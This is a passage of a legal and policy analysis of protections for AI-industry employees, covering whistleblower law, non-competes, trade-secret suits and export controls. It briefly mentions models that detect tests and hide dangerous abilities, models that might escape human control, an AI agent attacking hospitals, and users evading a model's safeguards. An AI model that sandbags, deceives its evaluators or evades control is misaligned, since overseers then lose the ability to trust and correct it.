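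The closest precedent may be *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), in which nursing-home employees called a state hotline about excessive heat in the building. The Board held that the act did not protect the calls because the callers were worried about the residents, not their own working conditions. A researcher who warns that a model might harm the public resembles those callers. The researcher could reply that a model able to evade control also endangers the employees who develop it, but almost any danger to the public would also endanger employees, so the limit in *Eastex* would then exclude very little.

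The petition on pacing was plainly a joint effort, but it concerned how fast companies should develop AI. The letter of 8 October is closer to the core of the act, because much of it concerns unclear rules, abrupt dismissals and employees' fear of speaking. It came after the dismissals, so it cannot have caused them, and it matters more for the people still at OpenAI. If several of them protested together against the dismissals, the act would probably protect them, provided they were not supervisors or managers and did not reveal trade secrets. Their protection would be stronger than what the dismissed researchers had for warning about the models.

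The researchers could also argue that OpenAI violated sections 1101 and 1102 of the California Labor Code, which bar employers from controlling employees' political activities. The state's supreme court held in 1979 that these activities include espousing a cause. A public call for AI companies to slow down might qualify, particularly if it asked for legislation. The researchers would still have to prove that OpenAI dismissed them for their posts and not for how they handled information.

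### Google's dismissals over its Israeli cloud contract

On 16 April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins at the company's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, to protest against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. In Sunnyvale, they occupied the office of the head of Google's cloud business. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and about 20 more within a week.

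Google said everyone it dismissed had taken part in disruption, while the organisers said some had been bystanders. Some of those dismissed filed a charge with the Board, arguing that they had protested peacefully about their own working conditions. The Board is not known to have ruled on the charge.

The Google employees faced the same subject-matter problem as the OpenAI researchers. They could argue that the contract was a condition of their work, because nobody should have to build tools for a war they oppose. Google could answer that choosing customers is a business decision, and that the protesters were trying to protect people in Gaza rather than its own employees. The sit-in created a further problem. In *NLRB v. Fansteel* (1939), the Supreme Court held that the act did not protect workers who had seized their employer's buildings. A short sit-in is much milder, but occupying an executive's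 office gave Google a reason for the dismissals that did not depend on anyone's opinions.

OpenAI's stated reason is neutral in the same way, but it is much harder to check. Protesters broadcast the Google sit-ins live, so outsiders could see roughly what had happened and argue about whether it justified dismissal. Only OpenAI, the three researchers and the people they wrote to know what was in the messages.

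### The safety executive dismissed in January 2026

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute earlier that year. In January it dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would allow pornographic content on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed her because she had discriminated against a male employee. She called the accusation "absolutely false", and the company said the dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised (CNN, 2026). Sayidali and colleagues add that she had raised child-safety concerns, and that OpenAI dismissed her within weeks of her objections. They think almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation.

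Beiermeister's legal position differs from the researchers'. She appears to have objected inside the company, so she may have told the right people. But pornography for adults is generally legal, and a risk to children from a chatbot is not the kind of catastrophe that SB 53 covers. She would need to have reported something like a suspected breach of the laws on child sexual abuse material or on selling adult content to minors. If she did, section 98.6's 90-day presumption of retaliation could help her. Federal labour law almost certainly would not, because a senior executive is a supervisor or a manager.

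If the evidence supports it, OpenAI's stated reason, discrimination against a colleague, would also be a stronger defence than the mishandling of information it has cited for dismissing the researchers. Discrimination is unrelated to an objection to a product, and an employer has a legal duty to deal with it. Mishandling information is much harder to separate from safety work that consists partly of sharing information.

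## The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Devin Kim and the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed can try to use California's whistleblower laws. Their colleagues in most other states have fewer legal options, because no federal statute protects private-sector employees simply for reporting that an AI system is dangerous. S.1792, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would provide that protection nationwide.

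### What federal law already protects

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after an accounting scandal destroyed the energy company Enron. The act protects employees of companies that have registered shares with the SEC or must file regular reports with it. It covers reports to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress about mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or about breaches of an SEC rule or any federal law against defrauding shareholders.

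The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what the SEC collects in cases worth more than $1 million, and gives them double back pay if their employer retaliates. It covers private companies, but only protects people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice-president at the property company Digital Realty, had complained only to senior management before losing his job, so the US Supreme Court held in 2018 that the act did not protect him.

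Both laws exist mainly to protect investors. Like the SEC rule that OpenAI's whistleblowers invoked, they can help an employee who believes a company has misled investors about a model's safety, but not one who reports a danger the company has disclosed accurately.

SpaceX's stock market debut in June 2026 brought xAI's staff under Sarbanes-Oxley, because the act covers subsidiaries whose finances appear in a listed parent's accounts. Congress made this coverage explicit only in 2010. According to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from two AI policy nonprofits, the Department of Labor had by then dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary.

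A listed company must also report regularly to shareholders, so its staff have more official statements to check against what they know. Suppose SpaceX told shareholders that Grok had passed strict tests for biological risk, and an xAI engineer knew that nobody had run them. The engineer could report this to a manager and sue if they were then dismissed for it. But a false statement normally breaks securities law only if it would matter to a reasonable investor, and SpaceX could argue that a fault in a chatbot matters little to investors in a company that also launches rockets. The listing came nine months too late to protect Kim. Anthropic's staff will gain the same protection once its share registration takes effect.

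### What S.1792 would let people report

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* with two other Republicans and three Democrats. wtfvote.us' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill-tracking page, gives its referral to the Senate's labour committee as the latest action. Its text protects reports of three things:

- a violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI;
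- a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire a state-of-the-art AI system by theft or other means.

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. It has no threshold for computing power or revenue. Its definition of AI is so broad that the bill would bind a hospital using diagnostic software as well as the company that developed the software. The main exclusion is for common products that contain AI, such as word processors.

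The bill also sets no minimum number of casualties, unlike SB 53. In the earlier example of an AI agent that attacks hospitals, the contractor, the product engineer and the safety researcher could all have a claim even if the tests pointed to only 40 injuries.

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees, so courts have already interpreted it. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling the Washington Post in 2003 that she had too few officers to keep parks and roads safe. She eventually won her job back. The appeals court that heard her case considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. It also said a danger does not qualify if it would cause harm only under speculative or improbable conditions.

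An AI researcher with test results showing that a model attacks hospital computers would probably meet this standard. A researcher who thinks the next generation of models might escape human control would have more trouble, because an employer could call both the timing and the mechanism speculative.

Unlike the federal employees' law, S.1792 requires the employee to report a failure to respond to the danger as well as the danger itself. Gitau and colleagues object that nobody knows what an appropriate response is, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to a cosmetic one. They overstate the burden when they say that a whistleblower would have to establish that the response was inadequate, since the bill requires only a reasonable belief that it was. The requirement causes more trouble for early reports, which are the ones a company most needs to hear. An employee who tells a manager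 about a danger on the day they discover it cannot yet point to any failure to respond.

The bill protects employees who report to a supervisor, a colleague they reasonably believe can investigate or fix the problem, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, or any member or committee of Congress. It also protects those who testify or help in an official investigation. It does not protect disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators, so it would not have covered what the OpenAI researchers told METR or Ryan Greenblatt. A private-sector employee in Chambers's position who spoke only to a newspaper would have no claim either.

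The bill's protection is also weak where trade secrets are involved. S.1792 doesn't exclude disclosures of trade secrets, but it protects only a "lawful act", and federal immunity for revealing a secret to an official applies only to reports of a suspected violation of law. The bill's definition of an "AI violation" includes an inadequate response to a danger, but the bill doesn't make such a response illegal. A company could therefore argue that an employee who gave a senator secret test results about a danger that broke no law had acted unlawfully and lost the bill's protection.

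### The complaint, the court and the money

An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, under procedures that Congress wrote for airline whistleblowers. The burden of proof would shift to the employer once the employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, as in California's test from *Lawson v. PPG*. Sarbanes-Oxley uses the same federal rules, and in *Murray v. UBS* (2024) the US Supreme Court held that an employee suing under that act need not prove retaliatory intent.

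If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, and the employee has not delayed it in bad faith, the employee can take the case to a jury in federal court. Gitau and colleagues praise the time limits for these lawsuits, which are six years after the retaliation or three years after the employee learns the key facts, up to a maximum of ten years. But the bill sets no deadline for the initial complaint, so the aviation law's 90-day limit would apparently apply. An employee who spent four months negotiating severance could lose the right to file a complaint and therefore the right to sue.

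S.1792 has a second drafting gap. It expressly applies the aviation law's burden of proof to complaints filed with the department, but does not mention it for lawsuits. Sarbanes-Oxley expressly applies that burden to both. A judge would probably fill the gap in the employee's favour, though Congress could settle this by adding one sentence.

An employee who wins gets reinstatement with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. How much the back pay is worth at an AI developer depends on whether it includes equity, which the bill does not specify. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, of which 44% to 57% is equity. If half of an engineer's pay is equity and the engineer is out of work for a year, double back pay comes to about $557,000 on salary alone and $1.1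 million with equity. A California appeals court held in *Shah v. Skillz* that stock options are not wages.

No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not force the employee into arbitration first. The Federal Arbitration Act preempted most of California's ban on forced arbitration, but it would not block this federal rule because Congress can make exceptions to its own statute.

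The bill also forbids retaliation in the terms of "post-employment". If OpenAI had barred a former employee from selling shares because that person had reported a danger to Congress, it could have violated the bill. OpenAI's 2024 threats would be harder to challenge, because the people it threatened had refused to sign an agreement and might not have reported anything.

### The defence bill and the House draft

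In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democratic co-sponsor, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Sayidali and colleagues thought attaching the proposal to that bill gave it its best chance of a vote. They listed coverage of contractors as one of the amendment's improvements, but S.1792 already covered contractors.

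The full Senate had apparently not passed its defence bill by mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, compared the House's version with one from a Senate committee. A later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. It also covers forests and water projects and has a final division called "Other Matters", so it could plausibly include an employment provision about AI, but whether the whistleblower amendment survived in it is unconfirmed. The text was still a bill on that date and could not protect anyone until both chambers passed it and the president signed it.

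The other proposal is a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Section 113 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) copies S.1792's recipients, procedure, remedies and ban on waivers almost word for word, but changes what an employee may report. It defines an "AI violation" as a breach of federal law and drops the danger standard and the category for security lapses.

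Section 113 may restore the danger standard through a cross-reference. It also protects any "lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the federal employees' law, which cover substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, gross mismanagement and refusals to break the law. If a court applied those categories to private companies, section 113 would be broader than S.1792 in some respects, and would not require a failure to respond. But the paragraphs are about government staff, so a company could argue that its employees cannot make a disclosure "under" them. If a court agreed, reports of dangers that break no law would be unprotected. Whether to protect those reports is the bill's most important question, and Congress should answer it explicitly in the text.

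The House draft would give employees more violations to report, because it would impose transparency duties on developers and require independent audits. An employee who knew that a developer had breached one of these requirements could report a violation of federal law without having to show that anyone was in danger.

### What preemption would do to SB 53

S.1792 would not override state law, but section 121 of the House draft would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The ban would last three years unless Congress renewed it. The draft defines development as what happens before a model's deployment, including training, testing and deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. General state laws, common-law remedies and rules about deployed models would still apply.

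| California law | Probable result under section 121 |
|---|---|
| Section 1102.5, the general whistleblower law | Survives, because it applies to every industry |
| The public-policy tort | Survives as a common-law remedy |
| SB 53's duties on testing and risk before release | Mostly overridden |
| SB 53's duties to report incidents after release | Probably survive |
| Section 1107.1, SB 53's protection for safety staff | Unclear |

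A developer would argue that section 1107.1 specifically regulates development, because it applies only to companies that train frontier models and protects the staff who assess those models. An employee would answer that it regulates dismissal, and that a company can obey it and still train any model it likes. The employee's reading seems to fit the draft's definition better, because the definition lists technical work and release decisions and does not mention employment. But that reading is far from certain to win in court, and an employee deciding whether to speak would have to expect years of litigation over it.

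Preemption would also weaken the laws that survive it. If federal law overrode SB 53's duty to follow a published safety framework, a researcher who reported a skipped test might no longer be disclosing a violation under section 1102.5. Transparency International U.S. (2025) and other groups made this argument in a letter to Congress that supported S.1792 but rejected preemption as a condition for it. The loss would be smaller if a new federal duty covered the same test, because section 1102.5 also protects reports of federal violations.

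In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan acknowledge the states' work on whistleblower protection but argue that AI's risks cross state lines. That is a good argument for a federal whistleblower law but a weaker one for removing state laws, because employers already comply with both federal and state retaliation laws.

Preemption has failed in Congress before. Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, a letter from a group of organisations, notes that the Senate rejected one attempt by 99 votes to 1 and that Congress later removed another from a defence bill. More than 200 lawmakers from 42 states have opposed preemption in a letter, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the House draft the best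 federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks that, as written, it would do more harm than good because of its preemption.

In September 2026, senators were negotiating a separate bill whose text was not yet public. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks and would override state AI laws. Such a federal duty could turn many warnings about dangers that currently break no law into reports of a violation, provided the same bill or S.1792 protected the people who made them.

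### Changes that advocates want, and the case against a broad law

Gitau and colleagues support S.1792 but want to widen it. Their most useful proposal is to cover anyone who has access to a developer's non-public system under a written agreement with the developer. Evaluators such as METR often work with developers through unpaid partnerships, so their staff are neither employees nor contractors of the company whose model they test. Under the current text, an evaluator who told a regulator that a developer had misreported its test results would have no claim against the developer.

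They also want to forbid contracts that discourage reporting, as the SEC's rule does. S.1792 would make a gag clause unenforceable against someone who had made a protected report, but would not punish a company for writing one. Many employees would never learn that they could ignore the clause.

To strengthen the response to retaliation, Gitau and colleagues would count equity as back pay, presume retaliation when an employer acts within 90 days of a report, and treat the withdrawal of a visa petition as retaliation. They would fine companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation, which means up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. California's maximum fine is $10,000. They also call for early court orders to protect an employee's job. This is less urgent because the airline procedure already lets the Department of Labor order reinstatement while a case continues,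 although federal judges have disagreed about whether courts can enforce such orders.

The most contentious proposal is to protect public disclosure when official channels have failed, when using them would be futile, or when a danger is serious and imminent. It resembles the commitment that the "right to warn" signatories sought from companies in 2024. Gitau and colleagues acknowledge that such protection would be unprecedented for private employees in the United States. They would exclude classified information, but a company could still lose trade secrets to a competitor because an employee reasonably but wrongly thought that reporting internally was futile.

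California business groups objected to SB 53 on the ground that only a test of illegality gives employers a clear standard. That objection applies with more force to S.1792, which covers far more employers and has no casualty threshold. The bill's supporters can reply that federal agencies have operated under the danger standard for decades. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, interviewed for Lawfare's *A Right to Warn*, said the bill's main achievement was to fill the gap for dangers that involve no violation of law, and that the most one could say against it was that it did not go far enough.

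### What Jacob Coxon could have gained by going to Congress

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a post on X saying that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 115 million views within days. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, Coxon had been at the company for four months, and his equity would have started to vest after two more.

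The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Jacob Coxon's resignation with bringing together three senators who had been on opposite sides of the AI debate. If this refers to the September negotiations, it may overstate the resignation's effect, because Ted Cruz, one of the three senators leading them, had already scheduled and cancelled a committee session before the August recess. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that Coxon was due to testify to the New York City Council on 5 October. He is not publicly known to have testified to Congress.

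S.1792 would not have protected the post, because the public is not a permitted recipient. It probably would not have protected the council testimony either, because a city council is neither Congress nor, in the ordinary sense, a regulatory or law enforcement agency. A senator would have been a permitted recipient of the same information.

It might still have failed on content. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about what competitive pressure would lead to. Such a forecast is hard to present as a specific danger to which the company has failed to respond. He also said that models now routinely detect when someone is testing them. He would have had a much stronger case with evidence that a particular model had detected a test and hidden a dangerous ability, and that managers planned to release it anyway.

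Suppose he had taken that evidence to a Senate committee while still employed, and Anthropic had dismissed him for it. Under S.1792 he could have sought double back pay and reinstatement with his seniority intact, which might have let his equity vest on schedule. Anthropic could not have used a confidentiality agreement to defeat the claim. Unlike readers of X, the committee could have demanded the company's records and questioned its executives under oath. But he would have had to give up the publicity, at least at first, and rely on the committee to act.

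## Limits on hiring rivals' staff and foreign nationals

Engineers who distrust their employer can join a competitor or start one, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. In California, an employer can rarely stop former staff from working for a rival and can usually sue only over information they take. Federal law restricts the employment of foreign nationals much more. It can limit a developer's ability to bring them into the country and the technology they may see at work.

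### Non-compete clauses in California and Britain

A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a competitor for a set period after leaving. Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code makes almost all such clauses void. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), an accounting firm had barred a tax manager, Raymond Edwards, from serving his former clients for 18 months after he left. The firm argued that the law should allow such a narrow restriction, but the California Supreme Court refused to read that exception into the statute.

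Since 2024, section 16600.5 has voided noncompete clauses regardless of where and when the employee signed them, and has let employees sue a company that tries to enforce one. The main exception lets owners who sell a business promise the buyer not to compete with it. Employers can also forbid staff to work for a rival while still employed, and can discourage them from leaving by granting unvested equity that they would lose.

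Most other states allow non-competes within limits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal competition authorities, tried to ban them nationally in 2024. A judge in Texas struck the rule down, and the FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025.

In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was using non-competes in Britain to keep some staff from joining rivals for six months, and some senior researchers for a year, while still paying them. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind staff contacted him every week in despair about their notice periods and non-competes. Microsoft competes with DeepMind for staff, so he had an interest in the matter.

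English courts treat a non-compete as void unless the employer shows that it protects a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets, and goes no further than reasonably necessary. If part of a clause goes too far, a judge can sometimes delete that part and enforce the rest, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Tillman v Egon Zehnder* (2019). DeepMind could argue that a researcher who knows how the next Gemini model works could save a competitor months of effort. But this knowledge goes out of date quickly, so it would be hard to show that a year-long non-compete is necessary. In November 2025 the UK government began consulting on options ranging from a limit on the length of non-competes to a ban.

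A DeepMind researcher who moved from London to San Francisco could invoke section 16600.5, and a California court would probably refuse to enforce the clause. An English court could still order the researcher to obey it, which would matter to someone who owned property in Britain or hoped to return.

### xAI's trade-secret suits against Li and OpenAI

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers, in federal court in San Francisco, alleging that he had copied confidential files about Grok to a personal device, sold about $7 million of xAI stock and accepted a job at OpenAI. According to xAI, Li admitted taking files. In September Judge Rita Lin temporarily restricted his work on generative AI at OpenAI while xAI tried to recover its material. No final judgment against him was publicly known by early December 2026.

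xAI probably could not have obtained that order if Li had left with only what he remembered. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act does not let a judge stop someone from taking a job, and any conditions on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misuse, not merely on what the person knows. Some states accept a theory called inevitable disclosure, under which an employee's new job is so similar to the old one that they cannot help using the former employer's secrets. A California appeals court rejected it in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), because it would create a non-compete that the employee had never signed.

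In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI under the Defend Trade Secrets Act and California's unfair competition law, accusing it of poaching staff to obtain source code and other secrets, according to Mealey's *Judge Dismisses xAI’s Employee Poaching, Trade Secrets Claims Against OpenAI* (2026). Judge Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but allowed xAI to rewrite its complaint. She found that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

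A company can become liable for secrets that a new employee takes from a former employer in two main ways:

1. The company itself misappropriates the secret. It must acquire, use or disclose the secret when it knows, or has reason to know, that someone obtained it improperly. Persuading an employee to break a duty of confidentiality also counts as improper.
2. The employee misuses the secret as part of the new job. The company can then be liable in the way that employers are for other wrongs their staff commit at work.

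xAI's second complaint did not meet either test. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports Lin's finding on 15 June that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets. xAI had relied partly on questions about Li's past work. Lin held that asking a new hire to discuss it does not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Almost every job interview includes such questions, so the opposite ruling would have exposed most employers in the industry to lawsuits.

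The second route was hard for xAI because OpenAI says Li never worked there (The American Bazaar, *Judge dismisses Musk’s xAI lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). xAI also had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from the other former employees, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. This time Lin did not allow xAI to amend its complaint.

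A company that suspects theft can search its own computers for signs that an employee copied files, but evidence of what the new employer did with them is usually inside the new employer. A plaintiff normally gets access to that evidence only after its complaint survives a motion to dismiss. After the February ruling, Sarah Tishler, a trade-secret litigator quoted by her law firm, Beck Reed Riden, thought that if xAI obtained a government-backed record that someone had stolen its secrets, and its case against OpenAI were still pending, the question would become what OpenAI knew and when.

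Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, had much better evidence when it sued Uber in 2017. Its former engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving to start a company that Uber soon bought. Uber had commissioned an investigation of Levandowski before completing the purchase and agreed to protect him against some claims by his former employer. These facts made it easier to argue that Uber knew about the files. The companies settled during the trial, and Waymo received Uber shares then worth about $245 million.

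An AI developer can recruit heavily from a rival as long as it neither seeks nor uses the rival's secrets. Many companies tell new staff in writing not to bring files from their old employer. That instruction would help little if managers ignored obvious signs of copying, because the law also covers a company that had reason to know about it.

### No-poach agreements

Companies that cannot stop their staff from leaving may be tempted to agree not to hire from each other. Several of Silicon Valley's largest employers made such agreements in the 2000s. In 2007 Steve Jobs complained to Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, that a Google recruiter had approached an Apple engineer, and Google dismissed the recruiter.

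The Justice Department sued Google, Apple and four other companies in 2010 over agreements not to solicit each other's staff, and settled the same day on terms that prohibited such agreements. Around 64,000 workers then brought a class action, arguing that the agreements had kept their pay down. In 2015 Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe settled for $415 million.

Section 1 of the federal Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A no-poach agreement whose only purpose is to limit hiring is automatically illegal, so the companies cannot defend it by showing that it did little harm. If the restriction is a necessary part of a legitimate joint project, a court weighs its effects instead. For example, a cloud provider might promise not to recruit the few engineers an AI developer lends it while the two companies build a data centre together. A promise never to hire anyone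 from the developer would be much harder to justify.

Under US law, workers harmed by a no-poach agreement can sue for three times their losses. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges, but have struggled to win convictions. In 2022 a jury acquitted the dialysis company DaVita and its former chief executive of conspiring with other employers not to recruit each other's staff. In 2025 the European Commission fined the delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million in its first case to penalise a no-poach agreement.

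The Sherman Act has no exception for AI safety. If two developers agreed not to recruit each other's safety researchers, they would face the same rule whether they wanted to keep both teams stable or to save money. Either developer could lawfully decide on its own not to recruit from the other.

### Deals that license technology and hire the staff

Since 2024, large technology companies have often paid to license a start-up's technology while hiring its founders and many of its staff. The start-up continues to exist, at least as a legal entity. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, including its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. Microsoft reportedly agreed to pay about $650 million, most of it for a licence and about $30 million for Inflection's promise not to sue over the hiring. Google made similar deals with Character.AI in 2024 and the coding company Windsurf in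 2025, and Nvidia made one with the chip designer Groq in December 2025.

These deals can avoid the usual American merger review. Companies planning a large purchase of shares or assets must notify the FTC and the Justice Department and wait before completing it. Hiring people is not such a purchase, and neither, generally, is a licence that leaves the start-up free to license others. The agencies can still investigate a deal that did not require notification, and can ask a court to block or undo it if it substantially reduces competition. But by then the staff may have worked for the buyer for months, and no court can order them back to the start-up.

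The FTC opened inquiries into several of these deals, including Microsoft's. In January 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency would examine whether companies were using such deals to escape review. Through early 2026, neither federal authority had sued to undo one.

British law is easier to apply to such deals because it covers the acquisition of an "enterprise", meaning the activities of a business, in whatever legal form. In September 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Inflection's team and its know-how, together with the licence, amounted to an enterprise, so the deal counted as a merger. It then cleared the deal because Inflection had been too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. Germany's competition authority also considered the deal a merger, but could not review it because Inflection did too little business in Germany. The European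 Commission took a similar view, but could not act after the EU's highest court limited the cases that national authorities could refer to it.

The deals can also divide a start-up's staff. When Google agreed to pay about $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology, it hired the chief executive and roughly 40 others. More than 200 employees stayed behind, and another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company days later. Some directors who negotiate such a deal may also be negotiating their own jobs with the buyer. Shareholders could sue over that conflict of interest, but employees who hold only unvested equity usually could not.

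### Foreign-born researchers and the $100,000 visa fee

American AI developers rely heavily on people who grew up abroad. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, studied researchers with papers at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, one of the field's most prestigious. Of the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A 2023 analysis by the National Foundation for American Policy found that immigrants had founded or co-founded 28 of 43 leading American AI companies. Neither figure measures how many people need a visa, because many researchers who grew up abroad are now citizens or permanent residents.

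The H-1B is the main temporary US visa for skilled workers. The government issues 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026). In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 with each new H-1B petition for a worker outside the country. The order did not apply to renewals, or to most people already in the United States on another visa, such as a student visa.

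Courts have disagreed about whether the president could impose the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas without Congress. A federal judge in Washington upheld it in December 2025. Judge Leo Sorokin voided it in June 2026 in a case brought by 20 states (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*), and an appeals court refused to revive it in July. Trump nevertheless renewed the order in September and added further restrictions on hiring skilled foreign workers (Anderson, 2026, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*). Appeals were still pending (Pavithran, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*).

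The Department of Homeland Security is also trying to impose a similar fee through ordinary rulemaking. Bureaucracy Times' *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026) puts the proposed amount at $103,265 and says the public had until 24 September to comment. The comment period addresses the complaint that the first fee skipped public consultation, but it does not settle whether Congress gave the department power to charge so much. No final version was publicly known by early December 2026.

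A large AI developer could easily pay such a fee, which is less than a fifth of what the median Anthropic engineer reportedly earns in a year. A young start-up or a nonprofit evaluator would find it much harder. Some leading researchers can avoid the H-1B by qualifying for an O-1 visa, which is for people of extraordinary ability and has no annual limit.

An H-1B worker's visa depends on having a sponsoring employer. Someone who loses the job generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change to another immigration status or leave the country. A foreign researcher who warns about a model may therefore risk losing the right to stay in the country, as well as their pay and equity. Changing employers voluntarily is easier, since an H-1B worker can usually start a new job once the new employer files a petition.

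Gitau and colleagues propose treating the withdrawal of a visa petition as retaliation. Employers must already tell the immigration authorities when an H-1B worker's job ends, so the law would have to distinguish withdrawing a petition because the worker was lawfully dismissed from threatening to withdraw it to keep the worker quiet.

### The deemed-export rule and Anthropic's foreign staff

A visa lets a foreign researcher work for an American developer, but export law can still limit what the researcher sees. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security counts releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export. Its rule, *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), treats this "deemed export" as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A release to an Indian citizen who later became a permanent resident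 of Britain would therefore count as an export to Britain.

The employer needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same technology to that country. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, an old but still useful guide, explains that the rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents (green-card holders), refugees or people granted asylum. Published research is also exempt. BIS adds that its regulations do not prohibit or regulate hiring foreign nationals. A company can hire someone to work on controlled technology, but may have to withhold the technology from them until it gets a licence.

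The rule used to matter more to chip designers than to AI developers, because the government had not put most AI technology on its control list. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a separate rule that added the weights of some advanced models to the list, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export law to restrict two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Officials feared that users could get past Fable's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. According to Mills, the department's letter required a licence to give either model to anyone outside the United States or any foreign person inside it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order to suspend access by all foreign nationals, "including foreign national Anthropic employees". The company turned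 both models off for every customer.

It is not publicly known how many employees the order affected or whether Anthropic cut them all off. A Reuters report carried by LBC noted that co-founder Chris Olah, researcher Andrej Karpathy and philosopher Amanda Askell were all born abroad. Reuters could not establish their citizenship, and Anthropic declined to say whether such staff would lose access. Being born abroad does not by itself make someone a foreign person under the rule, which excludes immigrants with green cards. Dean Ball, a former White House official, therefore went too far in suggesting that users should expect to have to prove their citizenship.

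Commerce removed the restriction on staff in two stages. A letter of 26 June ended the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for selected organisations, their foreign employees and "Anthropic's foreign national employees", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. So for four days a foreign engineer at Anthropic could formally use the less protected version without a licence but not the more protected one.

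The order's legal basis was doubtful for customers and stronger for some employees. A customer sends a question to a model and receives an answer, without seeing the source code or the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is probably not a "release" of technology. BIS has said that potential access is not enough to count as a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though experts can sometimes work out the source code from it. Commerce could reply that rivals can use a model's answers to train a copy, which is known as distillation.

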